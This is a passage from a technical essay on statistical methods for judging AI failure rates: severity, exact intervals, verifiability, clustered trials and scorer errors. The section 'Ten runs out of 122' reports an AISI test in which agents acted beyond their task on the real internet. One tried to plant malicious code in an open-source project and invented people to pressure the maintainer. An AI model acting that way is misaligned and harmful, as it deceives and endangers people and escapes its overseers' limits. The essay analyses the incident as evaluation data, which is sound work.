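Under the opposite null hypothesis, that $p$ is no higher than 1%, a high p-value can be mistaken for evidence that the null is true, which is the fallacy of acceptance. If a system is tested on one task and doesn't fail, the p-value is 1, but the claim that $p$ is below 1% has a severity of only 0.01.

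Power, by contrast, depends on the test plan and not on the result. If the evaluator accepts the claim of 1 in 100 only after seeing no failures in 300 tasks, the power at $p = 0.001$ is 0.741.

High power is desirable in a plan, but it limits what the evaluator can infer from an acceptance. After a clean result, the severity of the claim that $p$ is below 0.1% is 0.259, which is one minus the power at that rate. Mayo and Spanos derive a general rule from this relationship: the higher a test's power to detect a departure from the null hypothesis, the less severely a rejection tests the claim that the true departure is larger.

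People sometimes describe severity as power with the cutoff moved to the observed result. Glymour disputes this description in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*. It is at least incomplete, because after a rejection severity is one minus the power calculated with that cutoff.

### Why ordinary error bars fail near zero

Many evaluation reports give the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors instead of using severity or exact bounds. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. The approximation is bad when the expected number of failures is small, because the distribution of the count is then lopsided and the count can't be below zero.

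In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these error bars on simulated evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are based on resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, some of the ordinary intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the range from 0 to 100%.

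The assistant's case is much worse than the shortfall of 2.5 percentage points in this simulation suggests. Bowyer and colleagues spread the true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, so only about 1 in 100 of their simulated models had a failure rate below 1%.

Suppose an AI system's true failure rate is 1%. The ordinary 95% interval from 300 tasks then contains that rate in only about 80% of evaluations. Nearly all the misses make the system look more reliable than it is. Zero failures give an interval of zero width at 0%, and one failure gives an interval from −0.32% to 0.99%, which lies entirely below the true rate. The probability of getting one of these two results is almost 20%.

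With one failure, these error bars would just barely support the conclusion that the assistant fails less than 1 time in 100. The exact 95% interval does not support it, because it runs from 0.008% to 1.84%.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice and recommend either Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*. The Wilson interval is another approximation, which calculates the standard error from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed rate. For one failure in 300 the choice hardly matters, as Wilson's interval goes from 0.06% to 1.86%. An evaluator who has to guarantee a maximum error probability still has a reason to prefer the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, because Wilson's interval doesn't guarantee one.

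### Ten runs out of 122

Published counts can be harder to interpret than the assistant's. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

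If the 122 runs were independent trials with the same failure probability, the observed rate of 8.2% would have an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%, and the claim that the rate exceeds 4% would pass with severity 0.975. However, it isn't clear what this failure rate applies to.

The runs involved seven models. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore accounted for nine of the ten runs that contained unauthorised actions, and the other five models took none.

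| Model | Runs with unauthorised actions | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall rate is an average across these models and does not describe any one of them. It depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model, and it would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5.

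Even the 20.9% rate applies only to a specific setup. AISI deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The tasks came from only two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. So the population is something like further runs of the same model on these two challenges with the same setup, including its mistakes. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

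The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

The claim that Mythos 5 sometimes takes unauthorised action on the internet in this setup passes with a severity of 1, the maximum, because a system that never does so can't produce even one such run. This holds even if the runs were not independent or typical. AISI draws much the same conclusion when it says that the behaviour was possible.

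### Does sampling error invalidate severity?

A count can be unusually low or high by chance, which makes the severity calculated from it misleading. Rochefort-Maranda (2023), in *Sampling error*, considers this a fundamental flaw and presents his argument as mathematical fact. Small samples have large sampling errors, and if a small test has little power, only results exaggerated by chance are extreme enough to reject the null hypothesis. Severity is calculated from those same results, so it will be high precisely when the data are most misleading.

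*Severity and Trustworthy Evidence* (Spanos, 2022) examines Rochefort-Maranda's original example in detail. Rochefort-Maranda simulated ten observations from each of two populations whose averages differed by only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 6. By chance, the sample averages differed by 4.25, which was statistically significant. The claim that the true difference is above 0.1 was false, but it passed with severity 0.961.

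Spanos replies that this was a "bad draw". Adding one observation made the result non-significant, and so did starting the simulation from other random numbers. He also finds a downward trend in the ten differences, which suggests to him that the statistical model didn't fit the data.

This isn't very satisfying, because a real evaluator can't rerun events with different random numbers, and looking for a trend in ten points after a surprising result is close to data-dredging. Spanos himself says that ten observations are too few to check a model effectively.

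He can give a better reply by citing the severities of other claims. The claim that the true difference is above 4.25, the exaggerated estimate, has a severity of only 0.5, so a severity calculation doesn't support the exaggeration. The same is true of counts. After 30 tasks without a failure, the observed failure rate is 0%, but the claim that $p$ is below 1% has a severity of only 0.26.

A false claim can be expected to pass with high severity sometimes. If the assistant fails exactly 1 time in 100, one evaluation in twenty will find no failures, and in that evaluation the false claim that the assistant fails less often will have a severity of 0.951. Severity limits how often this happens. A single example, or a thousand picked from a much larger number of evaluations, doesn't show that the limit is wrong.

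However, Spanos's reply does not address Rochefort-Maranda's correct complaint that severity favours rejections caused by sampling error over the discovery of real departures from the null hypothesis. Rochefort-Maranda makes this complaint in *The severity score is fundamentally flawed* (2022), his answer to Spanos. How far this is a problem depends on which systems people test.

Suppose a laboratory tests equal numbers of systems that fail 10% of the time and systems that fail 5% of the time, and wants to approve only those with a failure rate below 10%. If it gives each system 30 tasks and approves those with no failures, it approves 4.2% of the bad systems but only 21% of the good ones, so about one approval in six is a mistake. If it gives each system 300 tasks, it can allow up to 21 failures and still approve just under 5% of the bad systems. It then approves about 95% of the good ones,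 and only about one approval in twenty is a mistake.

Every approved claim in both laboratories has a severity of at least 0.95, but a smaller share of the approvals from the larger evaluation are mistaken. This supports Rochefort-Maranda's advice to use the largest sample one can reasonably get. However, the share of mistaken approvals also depends on the mix of good and bad systems, which severity was never meant to include.

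## Which failure-rate claims can be learned

A larger sample makes mistaken approvals rarer, but no sample, however large, can establish certain claims. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) identifies which claims about probabilities an evaluator could establish with enough independent trials and which the evaluator could only refute.

### Verification with a small chance of error

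Genin and Kelly start from a case that doesn't involve chance. Suppose someone watches an unfamiliar computer program run and wonders whether it will ever halt. If it halts, they will see it happen and can't be wrong. If it never halts, they can never safely conclude this, because it might still halt a minute later. So the claim that the program will halt is verifiable, but the claim that it will never halt isn't.

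Random samples rarely exclude anything so cleanly. A system with any failure rate strictly between 0 and 1 could fail on any number of 300 tasks, so Genin and Kelly allow a risk of error, but one that the evaluator can make as small as they like. A hypothesis $H$ is *verifiable in chance* if, for every error bound $\alpha$ above zero, there is a method with two properties:

1. If $H$ is false, the probability that the evaluator concludes $H$ is at most $\alpha$ at every sample size.
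2. If $H$ is true, the probability that the evaluator concludes $H$ approaches 1 as the sample grows.

A method here is a rule that fixes, for each sample size, which results lead the evaluator to conclude $H$. After any other result, the evaluator draws no conclusion. The evaluator may use a different method for each bound on the chance of error. A single method that satisfied every bound would have no chance of error, which is the standard the halting program meets.

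A hypothesis $H$ is *refutable* if its denial is verifiable, and *decidable* if it is both verifiable and refutable. *Learnability in the limit* is a weaker property. It requires the evaluator's conclusions to settle on $H$, or on something that implies $H$, exactly when $H$ is true, but it sets no bound on the probability of error before they settle.

### The theorem for a single failure rate

Genin and Kelly prove that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of the *weak topology*. A topology describes mathematically which possibilities lie close together. In the weak topology, two probability distributions are close if they give similar probabilities to the events an evaluator can observe. If a trial can only succeed or fail, each distribution corresponds to one failure rate $p$, and two distributions are close when their failure rates are close. A claim about $p$ is then open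 if, for every rate that satisfies it, all sufficiently close rates satisfy it too.

A verifiable claim must be open. Suppose a claim is true at one rate but false at rates arbitrarily close to it. If a method verified the claim, then at some sample size an evaluator would have, say, a 90% chance of concluding it at the rate where it is true. For a fixed sample size, this chance changes smoothly with $p$. The evaluator would therefore have almost a 90% chance of concluding the claim at some nearby rate where it is false, which is far above any small error bound.

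For the other direction, Genin and Kelly construct a method. Applied to the claim that $p$ is below 1%, it tells the evaluator to accept the claim if the observed share of failures is below 1% by at least

$$t_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(\pi^2 n^2/6\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

This margin shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the evaluator will eventually accept the claim if the true rate is below 1%. But the method needs far more trials than necessary when failures are rare. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the evaluator can't accept the claim until about 136,000 trials, even if none of them fail, whereas the exact binomial bound needs 299. Part of the difference is due to a stronger guarantee, since the error probabilities at all sample sizes add up to no more than $\alpha$. The rest arises because the margin is based on a general-purpose inequality that ignores how little the count varies when failures are rare.

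### Four claims about the assistant

Take again the assistant that answers questions about orders, and assume that its trials are independent and its failure rate is fixed.

| Claim | Verifiable | Refutable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ is below 1% | yes | no |
| $p$ is at most 1% | no | yes |
| $p$ is exactly zero | no | yes |
| $p$ is at most 0.5% rather than at least 1% | yes | yes |

The claim that $p$ is below 1% is open because for every rate below 1%, even 0.999%, slightly higher rates are also below 1%. An evaluator can verify it with an error bound of 5% by accepting it whenever its severity is at least 0.95. The claim isn't refutable, because it is false at exactly 1% but true at rates just below 1%, which give almost the same results.

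Changing "below 1%" to "at most 1%" adds only one rate but reverses the classification. The claim is now true at exactly 1% and false at rates just above it, which give almost the same results. Genin (2022), in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, describes a similar asymmetry for the hypothesis that a coin is fair. The usual test rarely rejects the hypothesis if the coin is fair, but will probably accept it by mistake if the coin is very slightly biased.

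This difference hardly matters in practice, because no company cares whether its assistant fails 1% or 1.0000001% of the time. Strong evidence that $p$ is below 1% is also strong evidence that $p$ is at most 1%, since the first claim implies the second. The claim that $p$ is at most 1% counts as unverifiable only because Genin and Kelly require a method to succeed wherever the claim is true, including when $p$ is exactly 1%.

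Dale (2023) sets a weaker requirement in *Confirming the Null*. He calls a claim confirmable if some possible data would place the whole confidence interval within the rates the claim allows, so the claim must allow at least a small range of rates. "At most 1%" meets this requirement, but "exactly zero" doesn't. This is probably the more useful division for an evaluator because it separates claims that data could support from claims that no data could.

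A single failure refutes the claim that $p$ is exactly zero, with no risk of error if the scorer is right. No number of successes verifies the claim, since its severity stays at zero. But it is learnable in the limit, because the evaluator can assume it is true until the first failure and reject it from then on. If $p$ is zero, the evaluator is right from the start. If $p$ is positive, the probability of still being wrong after $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which approaches zero.

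The trouble is that the evaluator never learns which of these situations they are in. If the assistant fails 1 time in a million, they have a 37% chance of still believing that it never fails after a million trials. Learnability in the limit is therefore a very weak property. All four claims in the table have it, and so does the claim that $p$ is a fraction of two whole numbers, which no evaluator would ever have reason to investigate. (The claim that $p$ is *not* such a fraction doesn't have it.)

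The fourth claim is decidable only if the evaluator can exclude the rates between 0.5% and 1% in advance. The remaining rates then form two groups at least half a percentage point apart. The evaluation can't be relied on to justify this exclusion, because if $p$ is exactly 0.5% or exactly 1%, rates just inside the gap would give almost the same results. The evaluator can instead accept either verdict for rates in the gap and require guarantees only outside it.

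Claims about causes can be impossible to learn for a different reason. Suppose the developer gives the assistant a new instruction and its failure rate stays at 1%. The instruction may have made no difference, or it may have prevented all the old failures and caused as many new ones. The evaluator can't tell which happened from the two failure rates, however precisely she knows them. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use Genin and Kelly's theorem to show that any assumption strong enough to settle such questions in general from experimental results alone is itself statistically unverifiable.

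### How many trials it takes

Genin and Kelly's theorem guarantees that the evaluator will probably reach a true verifiable claim eventually, but it doesn't give a sample size. For the fourth claim, the evaluator needs a sample size and a cutoff such that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, and an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% has at most a 5% chance of not passing. The normal approximation to the number of failures gives

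$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{0.005 \times 0.995} + \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}\right)}{0.01 - 0.005}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}129.$$

The numerator is the sum of the chance variation at the two rates, and the denominator is the difference between those rates. With exact binomial probabilities, the smallest sample that works is 3,137 trials, and the evaluator accepts "at most 0.5%" if there are 22 or fewer failures. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.7% would pass about 56% of the time.

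The 300-task evaluation is about a tenth of this size. An assistant that fails 1 time in 200 satisfies the claim of "below 1%", but it has only a 22% chance of completing all 300 tasks without a failure, which the evaluator requires to accept the claim.

As the true rate approaches 1%, the required sample grows without limit. The next table gives the number of trials needed to distinguish various rates from 1%, with both error probabilities at 5%:

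| True failure rate | Trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 628 |
| 0.5% | 3,137 |
| 0.9% | about 102,000 |
| 0.99% | about 10.7 million |

When an assistant's true failure rate is close to the claimed limit, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. A developer who wants to show with a few thousand trials that an assistant fails less than 1% of the time therefore needs an assistant whose true failure rate is well below 1%.

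### Glymour's argument that severity does not converge

Evaluators who accept a claim whenever its severity reaches 0.95 may not get closer to the truth as they run more trials. *Asymptotics for Severity* (Glymour, 2026) gives proofs that severity fails to converge.

Glymour compares severity with power. Suppose a test checks whether an average is above $\mu_0$, and the true average is a higher value, $\mu_1$. As the sample grows, the measured average lies more and more standard errors above $\mu_0$. The test's cutoff is fixed, so its power approaches 1, but severity uses the actual result as its cutoff, which moves up as fast as the distribution of possible results.

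The severity of the claim that the average exceeds $\mu_1$ is the probability of a result no higher than the observed one, calculated as if the true average were $\mu_1$. If the true average is $\mu_1$, severity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. An evaluator who uses a threshold of 0.95 will then accept the claim 5% of the time, however large the sample. Glymour concludes that an evaluator can gain from a larger sample only by also raising the threshold towards 1.

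The calculation is correct, but it places the true average exactly on the boundary of the claim. Suppose instead that the true average is some value $\mu^*$, and that single observations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The severity of the claim is then

$$\text{SEV}(\mu > \mu_1) = \Phi\!\left(Z + \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\mu^* - \mu_1)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the chance error in the measured average, counted in standard errors, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. If $\mu^*$ equals $\mu_1$, the second term vanishes and severity has the uniform distribution that Glymour describes. If $\mu^*$ is above $\mu_1$, so that the claim is true, the second term grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and severity approaches 1. If $\mu^*$ is below $\mu_1$, severity approaches 0. It converges to the right answer everywhere except at the boundary.

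Counts of failures behave in the same way. The following table gives the probability that the claim "$p$ is below 1%" reaches a severity of at least 0.95:

| True failure rate | 300 trials | 1,000 trials | 3,137 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% | 95% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Only the middle row fails to improve with more trials. It varies slightly because failures come in whole numbers. The comparison with power is also uneven, because Glymour evaluates power away from the boundary of the null hypothesis. At the boundary, $\mu_0$, the chance of rejection stays at the chosen type I error probability regardless of sample size.

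Glymour's advice is still useful to someone who wants the probability of every mistake to vanish. With a fixed threshold, the chance of falsely accepting an assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time does not vanish as trials accumulate. Verifiability in chance permits this, but making that chance vanish requires raising the threshold. If the evaluator requires a severity of at least $1 - 1/n$ after $n$ trials, the chance of a false acceptance is at most $1/n$, and an assistant with any rate below 1% will still probably pass eventually. However, the evaluator then needs 644 clean trials before accepting the claim, instead of 299.

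The threshold can also rise too fast. If the evaluator required a severity of $1 - e^{-n}$ after $n$ trials, no run of successes would be long enough, because $n$ successes in a row give a severity of only $1 - 0.99^n$.

Glymour adds that no single rising threshold gives uniform consistency, because possibilities that lie close together take longer to separate. This limits how soon evaluators can recognise true claims. A rate of 0.99%, for example, takes 10.7 million trials. Evaluators can still control false acceptances, since a threshold of $1 - 1/n$ keeps the chance of one at or below $1/n$ for every false rate at once.

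### Falsification within a known number of tasks

Dale looks for claims that an evaluator can put at risk within a known number of observations. He leaves probability out and treats a hypothesis as a set of permitted patterns of outcomes. Suppose the hypothesis is that at most three tasks on a long list will ever produce a failure. It permits every pattern of success and failure on any three tasks, but not on four, because it excludes four failures. The *VC dimension* of a hypothesis, a measure from machine-learning theory, is the largest number of tasks on which it permits every pattern, which is 3 in this example.

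If the VC dimension is finite, the number of permitted patterns grows much more slowly with the number of tasks than the number of possible patterns does. The three-failure hypothesis permits 176 of the 1,024 possible patterns on ten tasks, and 1,351 of about a million on twenty. These counts hold whichever tasks the evaluator picks, so the evaluator knows in advance how many of the possible patterns would refute the hypothesis.

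If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no such assurance. For example, the hypothesis that the assistant never fails on requests in English places no restriction on other languages. One failure in English would refute it, but an evaluator whose first thousand requests were in French would have learned nothing about it from them.

Dale's criterion suits claims about which tasks on a list will fail, but doesn't help much with claims about failure rates. A long-run failure rate of 1% is consistent with any finite pattern of results, because later results could still bring the rate to 1%. To test a claim about a rate, an evaluator has to rely on some patterns being improbable.

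### Equivalence tests as severe tests

Developers often want to claim that an update made no difference, for example that the new version fails as often as the old one. No data can confirm that the difference is exactly zero, for the same reason that no data can confirm a failure rate of exactly zero. An *equivalence test* replaces this claim with a weaker one, that the difference is smaller than a stated margin. In Dale's version, the evaluator computes a confidence interval for the difference and confirms the claim if the whole interval lies within the margin. The evaluator rejects the claim if the whole interval lies outside the margin. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

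Suppose the observed failure rate is 1% for both versions and the margin is half a percentage point. With 300 tasks for each version, the 90% interval for the difference, which limits false confirmations to about 5%, runs from roughly −1.3 to +1.3 points, so the test is inconclusive. With 3,000 tasks each, the interval runs from −0.42 to +0.42, which confirms the claim. If instead the true rates are both 1% and the observed rates can differ by chance, the probability of confirmation with 3,000 tasks each is only about 24%, and raising it to 95% takes about 10,300 tasks for each version.

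Dale proposes to treat a confirmed equivalence claim as one that has passed a severe test. The data agree with the claim because the interval lies inside the margin. If the true difference were outside the margin, the interval would probably not lie inside it, and Dale counts any result where it doesn't as agreeing less well with the claim. He stresses that the investigator has to justify the margin, since almost any update would pass if the margin were wide enough.

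Under this reading, as under any pass-or-fail version of severity, a bare pass counts the same as a comfortable one. Another construction in Dale's paper reveals a more serious problem. It starts with a method for seven trials whose intervals miss the true failure rate at most 4% of the time. An altered method gives the interval "below 1%" after one exact sequence of outcomes, with failures on the first, third and fourth tasks only, and is otherwise unchanged. That sequence has a probability of at most 0.84% whatever the true failure rate, so the altered method still misses at most 5% of the time.

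An evaluator using the altered method could see three failures in seven tasks and report, at a 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below 1%. By Dale's criteria, the claim would have passed a severe test. Mayo and Spanos can avoid this conclusion because their first condition requires the data themselves to agree with the claim, and three failures in seven tasks don't.

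## Dependent trials, scoring errors and the step from test to use

Every severity calculated so far for the 300 tasks assumes independent trials, one fixed failure rate and a scorer that makes no mistakes. Applying the result to customers also assumes that the tested tasks resemble the ones customers will bring. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the formula still gives 0.951 when no failures are recorded, but the evaluation may have had a much smaller chance of exposing a bad assistant.

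### Nominal and actual error probabilities

In *Statistical Induction, Severe Testing, and Model Validation*, Spanos (2006) distinguishes the *nominal* error probability, which an evaluator calculates from the assumed model, from the *actual* one, which depends on how the data arose. Spanos shows that a small departure from the model can make the two very different, contrary to the common defence that all models are approximations and small departures do little harm. The example is a test of whether an average is above zero, with 100 observations and a nominal type I error probability of 5%. If every pair of observations has a correlation of 0.05, the actual probability is about 25%, and a nominal 95% confidence interval from the same data would contain the true average 58% of the time.

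A correlation as small as 0.05 matters because 100 observations form 4,950 pairs, and the correlations across all those pairs together multiply the variance of the average by $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$. The test's chance of detecting a true average of 0.3 also falls from 91% to 71%.

Spanos's remedy is *misspecification testing*. An ordinary test assumes the binomial model and checks which failure rates fit the data, while a misspecification test checks whether the data look typical of the model at any failure rate. Using the same data for both purposes need not be circular. Spanos shows that normally distributed data can be split into a part that carries the information about the average and spread and a part whose distribution doesn't depend on them. The binomial model allows a similar separation. The number of failures carries all the information about $p$, and given that number, every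 arrangement of the failures among the tasks is equally probable, whatever $p$ is.

Suppose an evaluation with six failures consists of 30 groups of ten related tasks. Under the binomial model, the chance that three or more of the failures fall in the same group is about 1.5%, so such a cluster would be evidence of dependence. The chance that all six fall in the second half of the run is also about 1.5%, and that pattern would suggest the failure rate rose over time.

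When every trial passes, the scores have only one possible order, so misspecification tests on them cannot detect violations of the model's assumptions. This happens just when the evaluator most wants to rely on the model. Treating the model as confirmed because the tests found nothing would be a fallacy of acceptance, which Spanos warns is especially easy to commit in this situation. Evidence about dependence between trials has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of an older version of the assistant that failed more often.

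A misspecification test can show that the statistical model is wrong, but not why. When the evidence is three failures in one group, the tasks in that group may share a difficulty, or the scorer may have misread all three answers in the same way.

### Groups of similar tasks

Evaluators often write one scenario and then vary the names, amounts or wording. The assistant will probably pass every variant if it understands the scenario and fail several if it doesn't. The evaluator therefore learns less from ten variants than from ten unrelated tasks.

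The *effective sample size* is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the dependent trials actually run. For $n$ tasks in groups of $m$, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(m-1)}.$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between two tasks in the same group. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The denominator is the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

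If the 300 tasks form 30 groups of 10 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the tasks are equivalent to about 81 independent trials. Putting 81 trials into the severity formula gives the claim that $p$ is below 1% a severity of $1 - 0.99^{81} \approx 0.56$, compared with 0.95 if all 300 tasks were independent.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller calculated standard errors for MGSM, a mathematics benchmark with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping by problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, allowing for the grouping by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large. At that ratio, the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

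The 0.56 is a heuristic, because the design effect describes the variance of the observed failure rate and not the chance of a clean result. That chance also depends on how the failures are spread over the groups. In each row below the true failure rate is 1% and the correlation is 0.3:

| How the failures are spread | Severity for "$p$ is below 1%" after a clean result |
| --- | --- |
| About 1 group in 31 has a failure rate of 31%, and the others never fail | 0.62 |
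| Each group has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution | 0.73 |
| In 3 groups out of 10, all ten tasks succeed or fail together, and elsewhere the tasks are independent | 0.89 |

The heuristic is somewhat cautious here. If the groups are independent of each other, no pattern with this correlation gives a severity below about 0.55. An evaluator who wants a severity of 0.95 without knowing the pattern can plan with the heuristic, and would need about 111 groups of ten.

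To account for this dependence, Miller calculates *clustered standard errors*, which estimate it from how far the scores in a group deviate together from the average. Like ordinary standard errors, they are zero when a test finds no failures, and they are also unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and puts the actual error rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that standard intervals failed, while intervals from a Bayesian model that represents the groups did better.

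### Many runs of one task

Repeated runs of one task are also a group, so the same formula applies. Each extra run of a task adds less information than the last, because the effective sample size per task can't exceed $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.3, thirty tasks give no more information than 100 independent trials, even with a million runs each.

In Miller's example, the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so reruns can cut the variance of the average score by at most two thirds, however many there are. He also advises against setting the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) to zero just to make reruns agree, because this changes the system under test. In another of his examples, it triples the variation between questions.

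Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, argues for running each prompt many times. He gave four language models about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. In the shallow version, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero. In the deep version, it answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. In the shallow version, 14.4% of all answers were failures, but 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures. Some of these pairs failed occasionally in the deep version, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

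Broadwater concludes that shallow evaluation systematically underestimates risk. This is right about individual prompts. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, three runs have a 14% chance of producing a failure, while 100 runs have a 99% chance. But the expected share of failures is 5% in both cases. If the runs are independent, as he assumes, running each prompt three times gives a less precise estimate of the average failure rate, not a systematically low one.

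His figures also show that reruns can add little evidence about the average failure rate. If every answer had failed independently with probability 14.4%, only 63% of the pairs would have had no failure in three runs, but 81.7% had none. If failure rates follow a beta distribution, this gap implies a correlation of about 0.8 between runs of the same prompt, though part of that correlation comes from pooling four models, one of which failed much more often than the rest. At that correlation, even unlimited reruns would increase the effective sample size by only a quarter.

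Repeated runs are the right design for a claim about one task. If thousands of customers ask the assistant where their order is in almost the same words, 300 runs of that request are a severe test of the claim that the assistant fails on it less than 1 time in 100, but they provide almost no evidence about how it handles refunds.

### Failures the scorer misses

Suppose the evaluator replaces the trained reviewers with a language model (*LLM-as-a-judge*) that detects only 70% of failures. An assistant that fails in 1% of trials then has a failure recorded in only 0.7% of them, so its chance of a clean result in 300 trials is $0.993^{300} \approx 0.12$. The severity of the claim that $p$ is below 1% falls from 0.95 to 0.88, and restoring it to 0.95 takes 427 clean trials instead of 299.

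More trials can make up for failures the scorer misses only if it has the same chance of catching every failure. Suppose it catches every wrong delivery date but no wrong refunds, and it caught 70% of past failures because the other 30% were wrong refunds. An assistant whose failures are all wrong refunds would get a clean result however many tasks it ran. The evaluator would have tested only for wrong delivery dates, and not the claim that the assistant rarely fails.

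A false alarm, by contrast, makes a good assistant look bad. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of correct answers, even a perfect assistant will have about six flagged answers in 300. The evaluator can have a person check every flagged answer with little effort. If all six are correct, the severity is 0.88 again. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 294 answers that passed.

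Having people check a random third of the answers that the scorer passed raises the probability of catching any given failure from 70% to 80%. If they find no failure, the severity rises to about 0.91. The checkers should not see the scorer's verdict before they label an answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended titles that aren't in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases the human labels towards that verdict.

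### Correcting the observed rate

Evaluators can also leave the scorer's errors in place and correct for them. If the scorer flags a share $s$ of real failures and a share $f$ of correct answers, it will flag answers at the rate

$$q = f + (s - f)\,p.$$

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this equation to turn a test of the failure rate into a test of the flagging rate. With $s$ at 70% and $f$ at 2%, the claim that $p$ is below 1% becomes the claim that $q$ is below 2.68%. Solving for $p$ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, together with a confidence interval:

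$$\hat{p} = \frac{\hat{q} - \hat{f}}{\hat{s} - \hat{f}}.$$

The hats mark estimates. People have to label some answers by hand to estimate $s$ and $f$, and when failures are rare, a small error in the estimate of $f$ can make the corrected rate badly wrong. Suppose the scorer flags 2.68% of answers and the true $f$ is 2%, which gives a corrected failure rate of 1%. Estimating $f$ at 1% would raise the corrected rate to 2.4%, and estimating it at 3% would make the rate negative. In the study of recommended titles, three of the four corrected rates for a film dataset fell below zero, with only three hand-labelled examples of titles outside the catalogue.

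Feng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by lowering the flagging rate below which a system passes. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 correct answers and ten failures, and the scorer marks 10,000 new answers. For a type I error probability of 5%, their formula lowers the passing threshold from 2.68% to about 1.88%, and most of the reduction comes from uncertainty about $f$. But even a perfect assistant would probably not pass, because the scorer flags 2% of its answers.

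In this case the evaluator would do better without the automated scorer. If people check 1,000 random answers from the current assistant and find no failures, the claim that $p$ is below 1% passes with a severity above 0.999. Feng and colleagues prove that their test is more powerful than one that uses only the hand labels only if the scorer is good enough. Their example uses a tolerated failure rate of 25%, where false alarms matter much less.

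The correction also assumes that the scorer makes the same errors on the new answers as on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions with known answers. The paper measured the scorer's quality by *Youden's J*, which equals $s - f$ and is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. On mathematics questions, its J was 0.40 and 0.52, respectively.

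Correcting two models' results with scorer error rates measured on only one of them can reverse the comparison. Fiedler found a case in biology where the corrected result favoured the less accurate model with high statistical confidence. An evaluator who measured a scorer's errors on last year's assistant has the same problem with this year's, and should label a fresh sample of the new assistant's answers before applying a correction.

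### Faulty answer keys

Many benchmarks score answers against a stored key, which can be wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. One question described 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer in the key was 2. Other questions contradicted themselves or had several reasonable answers. In a sample of 600 questions about images, the researchers rejected 352.

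For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures were due to such faults. If 5% of the questions have wrong keys, a perfect system will score about 95%, and no number of questions will show that its failure rate is below 1%. Evaluators make the opposite mistake when they dismiss the last few errors as noise. After the cleaning, no model that Vendrow and colleagues tested got a perfect score on most of the benchmarks. Most of the models failed a simple question about a pen used to stir coffee, which asked whether the pen or the coffee "got full of ink".

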